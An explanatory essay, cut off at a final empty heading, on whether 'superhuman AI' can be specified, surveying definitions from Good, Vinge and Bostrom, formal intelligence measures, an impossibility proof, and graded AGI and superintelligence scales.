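# Can "superhuman AI" be specified without saying what it could do?

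## What "superhuman" means and what a specification must say

"Superhuman AI" means artificial intelligence that does better than people at something. The word "superhuman" covers very different machines. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, and a chess engine beats every grandmaster. Since the 1960s, writers have also used the word, or similar ones, for a machine that would outdo people at science, persuasion, planning and anything else that takes thought. Companies, forecasters and governments now speak of building or preparing for such a machine, often without saying what it could do that people cannot.

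"Superhuman" is a comparative term, like "taller". A superhuman system is better than humans at a stated task or range of tasks, but the claim is incomplete until the speaker specifies which humans and by how much. People leave this out when they talk about calculators because calculators are so much better at arithmetic that the choice of humans doesn't matter. In harder cases, whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on which humans it is compared with.

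### Three questions in one word

People arguing about superhuman AI tend to confuse three questions: what the word means, how anyone would tell that it applies to a given system, and what such a system would do. All three have easy answers in the case of a calculator. It is superhuman because it multiplies numbers correctly in less time than people do, we can confirm this with a stopwatch and an answer sheet, and we know it will display the product.

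The chess engine shows that the questions are separate. Its superiority means that it wins games, and the test is to play against it. A spectator can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, since anyone who could always name its next move could play as well as it does. Theorists use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while still expecting it to reach its goal. The best-known definitions of a machine that would outdo people at everything define its superiority in a sentence, barely cover how to test for it, and give at most one example of what it could do.

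Here, a specification is a statement precise enough that people who disagree could tell whether a given system meets it. It therefore has to answer the first two questions, but it does not have to answer the third in full. "Wins a match against the world champion" is a good specification even though nobody can write down the winning moves, though it does state one thing the system could do, which is win. Much of the disagreement over superhuman AI is about how much a speaker must say about what a system could do before the word "superhuman" has a definite meaning. The most demanding answer is an operational definition, which names the test, the threshold and the conditions under which the word applies.

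### Definitions from Good to Bostrom

The idea of superhuman AI is older than the term. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing did not name any task in that warning that the machine would do better.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he inferred that such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design even better machines. Repeating this step would produce an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good therefore concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people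 need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The derivation depends on the word "all". If it were weakened to "nearly all", machine design might be among the exceptions. Even with "all", a machine could be better than every human engineer and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only with the added premise that the machine can design a better one.

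He also estimated the machine's worth without listing anything it would do. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more, and suggested a million Keyneses, though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to need great skill with ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly, but that is a requirement for building the machine, and meeting it would not by itself show that the machine had become ultraintelligent.

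In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition and widened the range of candidates. He wrote that greater-than-human intelligence might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from close interfaces between people and machines, or from biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described signs that it was approaching, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, but gave no test for whether it had arrived.

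Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster. "Strong superhumanity" is something more than that, though he conceded that it is "hard to say precisely" what. As an illustration, he doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand subjective years would produce a single human insight. He thought most speculation relied on the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind. This is a problem for anyone who wants a specification, because he considered the strong kind more important but could not describe it precisely.

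The now-standard term "superintelligence" already appears in Vinge's essay, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up a few years later. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He kept Good's standard of comparison, the cleverest people, but relaxed "all" to "practically every", and required the fields to include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community because, in his view, they are not intellects, even though they do things that no individual can. They also do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*,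 a mailing-list post, took up the distinction between weak and strong forms, with a version of the dog example, and admitted that the line between them may not be clear-cut.

His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition most people now quote, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest". In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, her notes for an online group working through the book, Katja Grace (2014) warned that the definition was still vague and that clarification would follow. The 2014 definition makes the comparison with "humans" rather than with the best human brains, as in 1998.

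The book then distinguishes three forms. The first, according to Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, is a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A passage of the book reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) says that an emulated mind sped up a million times could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours).

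A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo explain that its overall performance, across many very general domains, must vastly outstrip that of "any current cognitive system". The standard is no longer a person, because present-day humanity already outperforms any individual and would otherwise count as a superintelligence itself.

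The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, takes this to mean that the system can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, though it need not be better or faster at the tasks people can do. This reading does not fit easily with the general definition, because a system that did not exceed people at anything they do would count as superintelligent only if most of the "domains of interest" were ones in which people cannot work at all. The speed form raises the same problem as Vinge's dog, since it is unclear whether a typical mind given a thousand years would get as far as the best mathematician gets in ten.

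Bostrom answered the worry that these are three different things under one name by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. The forms differ in direct reach because each is suited to different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually bring about the other two. This may well be true, but counting indirect reach makes "could do" very broad, since a system then gets credit for whatever its successors might do.

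A narrow superhuman skill is superiority to humans at one task or a small family of tasks, as with calculators and chess engines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. These two categories and superintelligence do not form a neat sequence of levels. Grace points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many of them and will look "very super-human". Value to an employer does not settle what counts as superhuman either. Companies will pay more for some machines than for a person, and Grace notes that in that sense even a microscope might be superhuman.

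### What a full specification must fix

To make a claim of superhuman performance checkable, a speaker must specify the tasks, the reference class, the resources and time allowed to each side, the margin, the reliability, and who judges.

Grace lists some of the tasks that "human-level AI" could cover: anything a person can be paid for, anything a person is good for, mental tasks only, or even mental tasks like daydreaming. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures performance on the tasks it contains but leaves open how far success extends to other tasks.

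The reference class is the group of humans in the comparison, such as average adults, working professionals or the best in the world. Writers switch between these groups without noticing. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, sees no principle that would prevent an AI more intelligent than the average person "or even any person alive", which are very different achievements. Grace also asks how many humans the machine has to match. Measuring the chosen group's performance on the same tasks gives a human baseline, which is the score the machine has to beat.

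Whether an AI counts as superhuman depends on the resources available to it and to the human. Grace observes that matching a person at any price is a different accomplishment from matching a person at a person's wage, with different social consequences. Vinge guessed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test, so a person with a computer is a much stronger opponent than a person without one. Time is a less obvious resource. A speed superintelligence is superhuman only when time is limited, because by definition it does what a typical mind could also do, given long enough.

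None of the definitions quantifies the margin. Good wrote "far surpass", and Bostrom wrote "much smarter" and later "greatly exceeds". Some tasks leave no room for a large margin. A careful adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. The gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance is called headroom.

Reliability concerns how often the system has to succeed. A program that finds a brilliant proof once in a hundred attempts and otherwise produces nonsense is superhuman if judged by its best result, even though it is useless on average. Good saw a version of this problem in chess, where a machine might sometimes win a "hollow victory" over a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory.

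Finally, a specification must say who judges the system's performance. Anyone can check a multiplication, but people have to use their judgment to assess scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, the three abilities Bostrom singled out. If the system is much better than its assessors, they may be unable to tell a superior answer from one that merely impresses them.

A claim can fix all six points, such as the claim that an engine will score at least 75 out of 100 in a match against the reigning world champion, or none of them, such as the claim that AI will be superhuman at strategy.

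| What must be fixed | The chess claim | The "strategy" claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Chess, from shuffled starting positions | War, business, poker or elections? |
| Reference class | The reigning world champion | A general, a general staff, an average manager? |
| Resources and time | One named laptop; the same clock for both players | Open |
| Margin | 75 points or more | Open |
| Reliability | One match of 100 games | Open; a single campaign may turn on luck |
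| Judge | The rules of chess and an arbiter | Historians, shareholders, the losing side? |

Good proposed the shuffled starting positions as his own remedy for the hollow victory. Permuting the pieces on the back rank, with the bishops on opposite colours, gives 1,440 essentially distinct openings and makes memorised traps nearly useless. The other entries in the chess column are equally definite. On the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players, an expected score of 75 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 190 points. If the two sides were equal and never drew, the engine would reach 75 points by luck less than once in a million matches. Holding the match can therefore settle a disagreement about the engine, whereas two people could watch a system for a year, agree on everything it did, and still disagree about whether it was superhuman at "strategy".

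### Four positions

People disagree about whether the broad claim about superhuman AI must look more like the chess column before it means anything definite. One view is that it need not, because "better than any person at every intellectual task" is already a meaningful comparison that people can understand and reason from without a list of feats. Others hold that someone must first specify tasks and thresholds, either as a single test or as a graded definition with several levels, and that until then no evidence can count for or against the claim. A third group objects to the comparison itself, because abilities are many and partly independent, so no single scale runs up through human intelligence and beyond it. A fourth view is that the term works mainly as a promise that draws money, work and policy towards a technology before it exists, and can do so even if nobody ever specifies it.

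## The case that comparison with humans is enough

Chess players often accept that one player is better than another without asking what the better player will do. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked what such a claim means. He compared the former world champion Garry Kasparov with an imaginary "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the move that looks best to him, whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is better might therefore seem to have no content.

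He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. He expects the final position to be one of the vast number in which Kasparov has won, and the more probability he puts on those positions, the better he takes Kasparov to be. He can't describe the final position in advance, but the belief has content because a draw or a win for Mr. G would be evidence against it. The belief that a machine is superhuman at chess has content for the same reason.

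### Why nobody can list the moves

Defenders of this view add that Vingean uncertainty makes it impossible in principle to list a superhuman AI's moves in advance, since anyone who could write the list would play just as well. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves because it played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents this unpredictability as a formal impossibility result.

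Vinge had the same difficulty as a novelist. In a passage that Arbital quotes, he says he never wrote a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but once submitted a similar one. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Unpredictability alone doesn't show skill, since a beginner who moves at random is unpredictable too. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move by lottery, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves in that position. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something you missed and that your position is worse than you believed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it has blundered.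 You can hold both views because you can't work out every line of play that follows from your forecasts.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that predictable endings are common. A pinball bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, but nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. One reader replied that if you knew the odds of each bounce, you could calculate where the ball ends up, whereas the odds you assign to each of Kasparov's moves would not tell you that he wins unless you also knew he was trying to. Another reader brought up the thermostat, which is harder to dismiss because it does act towards a goal. If it is set to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on. That reader concluded that every control system works this way. This seems right, and it means that a predictable outcome shows only that a system is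 steering towards something. To claim that Kasparov is superior, you also have to compare him with his opponent, Mr. G.

The chess argument is also a weak excuse for not saying what superhuman AI could do. A sceptic who asks this usually wants to know about outcomes, such as whether the system could cure a given disease or win a given war, and doesn't expect to hear the method. Under the chess argument, we can predict outcomes even when we can't predict the moves, so Vingean uncertainty is a good reply only to a sceptic who demands the method.

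### Putting a number on "better"

The Elo system turns beliefs like Yudkowsky's into numbers. If D is one player's rating minus the other's, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 per game, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Someone who has never seen either player play can therefore forecast that the higher-rated player will score about 91 points in a 100-game match with the first lead, or about 99 with the second, and the result can show that the forecast was wrong.

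A draw counts as half a point, so the expected score is not the same as the chance of winning. A player could score 91 points in 100 games with 91 wins and 9 losses, or with 82 wins, 18 draws and no losses. Someone who wants "superhuman" to mean that the machine never loses needs to say so separately, because the rating doesn't determine how often it loses.

Ratings also predict results between players who have never met. Under the formula, a player with a rating lead of D points has an expected score 10^(D/400) times the opponent's. So if A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, A should outscore B by ten to one and C by a hundred to one. This prediction could easily be false, because no set of ratings would fit a game where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Where the ratings do fit, a chain of intermediate opponents can place an engine far above any human,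 even if humans have only played the weaker engines.

Elo ratings can compare an engine with a grandmaster only if a chain of games connects them. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would leave every forecast unchanged. If one list comes from games between people and another from games between engines, subtracting a grandmaster's rating from an engine's gives a meaningless number until enough games connect the two lists.

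All of this relies on a known goal and a rule for scoring the result, both of which chess provides. Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov wants. His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving, provided that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. Without the first condition, he has no idea where the car is going. "Superhuman AI" in the broad sense doesn't specify a goal, so anyone extending the chess argument to it has to find a substitute for the goal and the scoring rule.

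### Averaging over every environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without any particular goal by covering all of them. In their model an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The agent is defined by the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has seen so far. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference machine (an idealised computer). Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments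 count for far more than complex ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

A machine would be superhuman on this measure if its Υ were higher than a person's. The definition lists no feats, and it separates narrow from general ability. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue would score very low, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else.

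Nobody can calculate the score exactly, for a machine or for a person, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. The choice of reference machine causes more trouble, because it can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose only two environments existed, with programs of 3 bits and 10 bits. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024, about 0.113, and B's is about 0.063, so A ranks as more intelligent. On a reference machine that swaps the two program lengths, B scores about 0.125 and A about 0.013, so B ranks higher even though neither agent has changed.

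In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the full measure has this defect in an extreme form. Any agent that a computer could run gets nearly the highest possible score under some choice of reference machine. Under other choices, AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to do as well as possible across all environments, gets nearly the lowest. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

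Leike and Hutter also showed that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every one and better in some. For each agent, some environments reward exactly what that agent would do and punish every departure from it. If an environment rewards only the behavior of a particular mediocre chess player, a superintelligence can do as well as he does only by imitating him. A defender therefore can't avoid choosing weights by defining a superhuman machine as one that does at least as well as people in every environment and better in some, even though such a machine would come out ahead under any weighting.

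The obvious reply is that nobody cares about such worlds. Legg and Joel Veness later made a practical test, AIQ, which generates random programs in a simple programming language, uses each as an environment and averages the rewards an agent earns. Sampling gets around the problem of computation, and the simple language keeps out the most contrived environments. But someone still has to choose the language, and that choice determines which kinds of task count most. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" also leaves open which kinds of task count most.

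### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to find a common unit for how well a system achieves its goal. His method is to rank all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, find the share that are at least as good as the one it reached, and take the base-two logarithm of one over that share. The result is the system's optimization power in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, gives the example of a system that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good, so the result is 2 bits.

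In a larger example, a driver has eight deliveries to make in any order and wants the shortest route. If a human dispatcher finds the 40th best of the 40,320 possible orders, one order in 1,008 is at least as good, so the dispatcher scores about 10 bits. A program that finds the best order scores about 15.3 bits, which is the most any future program could score on this problem. The program therefore beats the human by about 5.3 bits, and nobody had to know either route in advance to make the comparison.

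The margin can mislead, however, because it depends only on how the outcomes rank. The dispatcher's route might be two minutes longer than the program's or an hour longer, and the number of bits would be the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, measured from the worst outcome. But adding an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening can then lower the measured power of every real achievement as far as you like. The review ends without a satisfactory measure.

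Counting every outcome equally is also unrealistic, so the review replaces the simple share with a default probability, the chance of doing this well if the system took no action or some standard one. One reader of the review pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The default has to reflect this, and the reader thought that working out the right default was most of the problem. The same reader imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. The measure gives vastly more credit for pressing the first.

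A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post raised a related objection, pointing out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things and asking what set intelligence apart from them. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain, and the post itself defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The word "efficient" prevents a system from getting full credit for results it achieved with enormous resources. This is a sensible fix, but anyone who relies on it has to say how to account for resources and which domains to include.

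Yudkowsky conceded that we can't calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, but he defended the measure as an ideal against which to compare practical methods. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a later forum post, thought the measure was of little practical use and preferred AIQ. Another defended it against the complaint that it leaves out resources such as memory and processing time.

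### When nobody knows the goal

Both measures require a definition of success. Legg and Hutter write a reward into each environment, and Yudkowsky starts from the system's own preferences. He saw a danger in this, because any outcome can look like a triumph if people can choose the goal afterwards. For example, 30 coin flips produce one particular sequence out of about a billion. If we then suppose that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, we would credit it with 30 bits of optimization power.

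His safeguard is to describe a system as pursuing a goal only if doing so shortens the description of what happens, even after counting the length needed to state the goal and how powerful the system is. The 30 coin flips fail this test because stating the supposed goal takes as long as writing out the sequence. When you don't know the goal, you infer it from some of the evidence, infer the system's capability from some more, and check whether the result predicts the rest.

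This method works well for a system that already exists. If a machine kept turning small sums of money into large ones in ways no trader could predict, observers could infer its goal and expect it to succeed again. But companies and governments are mostly talking about systems that nobody has built yet, so there is no track record to draw on.

Arbital goes further and suggests that we could recognise superhuman intelligence without ever learning the final goal. Suppose people found a giant alien machine. They might see that its metal pipes were a stable and efficient mechanical solution and that its superconducting cables carried power with little waste, and conclude that its makers were more intelligent than humans. That conclusion seems reasonable, but the finders could reach it because they already knew what pipes and cables are for and what counts as doing the job well. They compared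 the aliens with human engineers at carrying power, a task with a fairly clear scoring rule. Still, they didn't need to know the final goal, and a defender of the comparative view can fairly say that this is a significant thing not to need.

### A proof that superhuman AI cannot exist

If a bare comparison with humans has definite content, people should be able to deduce things from it. Ismail (2022) tried to do this in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, which considers two-player games where both sides see every move. He calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and experts never judge its strategy to be below average for human players. One player outperforms another if its expected payoff is strictly higher when the two play repeatedly and take turns in each role.

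He then assumes that the human can read and copy the AI's source code at any point and so knows its strategy (Access), that the human makes the best reply to that strategy (Rationality), and that the AI may not copy the human's brain to predict what the human will do (Freedom of the Mind). He derives a contradiction from these assumptions and concludes that no such AI can exist.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players alternate turns and the player to move can either stop the game or let it continue while the total prize grows. In a version with ten turns, the player who stops at turn t gets t + 1 points and the other gets t − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved first gets 12 and the other gets 10. (Ismail's proof uses the same payoffs for stopping at once and the same maximum for the first player.) At turn ten, the player to move gets 11 points by stopping and 10 by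 continuing, so a player who cares only about points will stop. The opponent foresees this and prefers to stop at turn nine, for 10 points rather than 9. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn, so the first player stops at turn one with 2 points and the other gets 0.

An AI that reasoned this way would do badly by human standards, because experimenters have repeatedly found that people in long centipede games continue at first and earn far more. So Ismail's third condition requires the AI to continue with a reasonable probability. But the human has read the AI's code and can stop just before the AI would. If the AI is certain to stop at turn ten, the human stops at turn nine and wins by 10 points to 8. Ismail concludes that the human outperforms the AI, which contradicts the second condition.

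That last step doesn't hold in general. The human's best reply earns the human as many points as possible, but the AI can still earn more. Suppose the AI continues until its final turn, where it stops with probability 0.6. When the AI moves second, a human who knows this strategy expects 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.2 points from playing to the end, which beats the 10 points for stopping at turn nine. So a rational human plays on, and the AI's expected score is 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.6. When they swap roles, the human's best reply has an expected score of 9.2, and the AI's is 9.6. With these payoffs, the AI scores higher on average in both roles, even though the human knows its strategy and replies perfectly. The AI doesn't need to read the human's mind to do this, so the contradiction disappears.

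The assumptions would be a problem even if the proof were sound. Under the Access assumption, the human can study the AI's strategy in full, but the AI can't study the human's. Under the same rules no chess engine would be superhuman, because a human who can read and copy the engine's strategy can play its moves and score at least half the points over a match with both colours. Yet Ismail notes that people widely accept the top engines as superhuman. They mean that such an engine beats a person who doesn't have a copy of it. Ismail acknowledges that if any one of the three assumptions fails, a superhuman AI remains possible.

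The attempt still helps the comparative side in one respect, because Ismail's definition mentions no feats and is precise enough for one person to build an argument on it and another to find the mistake. But it could not define good play in every game by comparison with one opponent. A chess player who beats everybody is a good player, but in the centipede game a player can finish ahead of the opponent by stopping at once and still do much worse than two ordinary people who let the prize grow. Ismail added the third condition to deal with this, and it depends on the judgment of human experts.

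### Letting the sceptic choose the task

A defender of the comparative view can also answer the demand for a list by letting the critic choose the tasks. "Name any intellectual task and a way of scoring it, and the machine will beat the best person at it" specifies no tasks, but it is a bold prediction that a single defeat would refute. The claim that an engine is superhuman at chess also covers every opponent and every opening without naming them. Good's definition does the same with "all the intellectual activities of any man".

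The claim is almost certainly false, though, if the sceptic may choose any task. Leike and Hutter's result guarantees that some contrived task will defeat the machine, and a sceptic can always choose a task that leaves no room to beat humans, like noughts and crosses. Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" avoids both problems, since a machine can lose or draw at a few odd games and still qualify. But then even ten defeats don't refute the claim unless the speaker has said how many are too many and which domains are of interest.

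The sceptic also has to offer a way of scoring each task that the defender will accept. They could probably agree quickly on how to score theorem-proving or weather forecasting, but they might never agree on how to score wisdom, which was on Bostrom's 1998 list, and then they couldn't test the comparison.

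## The case that tasks and thresholds must come first

When a sceptic and a defender can't agree on how to score wisdom, people who want tests first conclude that the defender hasn't yet said anything checkable about it. They argue that no observation could settle whether a particular system is "better than people at everything" until someone names the tasks, the humans to compare it with and the pass mark, though they don't deny that the phrase means something.

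In 2023, the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT were already AGI because they could discuss and do such a wide range of things. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, placed the same chatbots at the lowest level of AGI because they were too often wrong. The two sides disagreed about how well a system must do each thing to qualify, so further tests of the chatbots could not have settled the dispute.

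Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, writes that "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". It also matters that the tasks are fixed before anyone sees the results, because today's systems are uneven. Once the results are known, someone who calls a system superhuman can nearly always find tasks that it does better than people, and a critic can nearly always find tasks that it does worse.

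Technical writers, like salesmen, leave these gaps. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question "compared to which humans?" but sets it aside as beyond its scope. It then defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general AI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. The UK's AI Security Institute is more specific in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which states that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. This claim doesn't give the margin, but it names the task and the comparison group, so a reader can ask to see the scores behind it.

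### Single tests and graded levels

The simplest remedy is one hard test. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1,000,000 within several months. The result is easy to check, but a gambler who staked all the money on one fair bet to multiply it by ten would also pass one time in ten. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating written mathematical proofs into symbols. Morris and colleagues welcomed the idea of attaching tests to a definition, but pointed out that although failing some of these tasks may mean a system is not an AGI, passing them all may not be enough to make it one.

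"Levels of AGI" grades systems on how well they perform and how widely. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms 100% of humans. A system can reach each level in a narrow field or in general. The chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, count as superhuman narrow AI. A system that reached the top level across a wide range of non-physical tasks would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

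The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The choice of comparison group can make an enormous difference. A poor translator of Finnish would beat nearly everyone in a representative sample from Britain, since few Britons know any Finnish, but might come last among people who can read the language.

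The top level also requires no margin, so an AI that barely beats the world's best at each task would qualify, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence must "greatly" exceed people. It is also hard to show that a system outperforms everyone. If an AI beats 300 skilled people chosen at random, that is strong evidence, at the 95% confidence level, that fewer than 1% of skilled people could beat it. But in a profession with a million members, 1% is 10,000 people. In chess, an AI can be tested against the strongest player because the world championship identifies one, but there is no such contest for diagnosing a faulty boiler or running a school.

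Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open and proposed no benchmark. They said only that the share of tasks a system must pass would be very high and probably below 100%. So although their superhuman level is much clearer than the word "superhuman" alone, two people could still disagree about whether a given system had reached it.

### A scale that ends at an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and specifies tasks to test for it. The test adapts a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human ability tests. It covers ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10% of the total score.

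Some of the thresholds are very precise. To earn the 2% for common sense, a system must score above 85% on one named set of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about everyday morality. Science is also worth 2%, and a system earns all of it by showing proficiency in two of physics, chemistry and biology. Top marks in two American school examinations are enough to show proficiency in physics. By these rules, Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57%.

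The rules make the scheme checkable, but they also prevent it from measuring anything above human level. A machine that knew more physics than any living physicist would get the same score as one that had done well in the school exams, and brilliance at mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues list superintelligence as a related concept, but they define it in Bostrom's words and attach no tests to it.

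Even with the tasks settled, someone has to decide how to combine the results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models' scores under different kinds of average. GPT-5's marks for the ten abilities, each out of ten, were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. Their ordinary average is 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a single total can hide a crippling weakness and recommend publishing all ten marks.

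### A margin without a feat

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has defined levels well above human ability. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The group has since replaced this milestone with a somewhat weaker one, the Automated Coder. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out the full series of levels, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the wording of the first level.

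| Milestone | What the AI must achieve |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | It can do all AI research and development without people, and it matches the top human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
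| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Unlike Good's and Bostrom's definitions, the last one specifies how much better than people a superintelligence must be, without naming anything the machine could do. In chess, for example, if the best human were rated 400 Elo points above the median professional, a superintelligence would need to be rated 800 points above the best human, and should score about 99 points against them in a match of 100 games.

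The margin depends on the scale, however. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimates that the top researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, is about four times the median researcher's. If the median researcher scores 1 and the top researcher 4, the gap is 3 points, and a lead twice as large puts the AI at 10, or two and a half times the top researcher's score. But if the gap is measured as a ratio of four to one, doubling it means multiplying the top researcher's score by four twice, which puts the AI at 64, or sixteen times that score. On some scales, no AI could meet the definition. If the median professional gets 70% in an exam and the best gets 95%, an AI with twice that lead would need 145%.

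*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures the margin differently. At the scale's highest level, an AI must beat teams of experts in every family of tasks tested and keep improving itself at an increasing rate. For each family, the tester divides the AI's average lead by the standard error, a measure of how far the average might be off by chance. The result must reach a set threshold, such as 2.

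This condition makes sure that the lead is real but doesn't require it to be large. Say an AI leads the experts by an average of 1 point out of 100, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 10/√100, or 1 point. The average lead divided by the standard error is then 1, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks and the same average lead, the standard error falls to half a point and the ratio rises to 2, so the AI meets this condition for superintelligence only because the test is longer.

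### Marking the definitions

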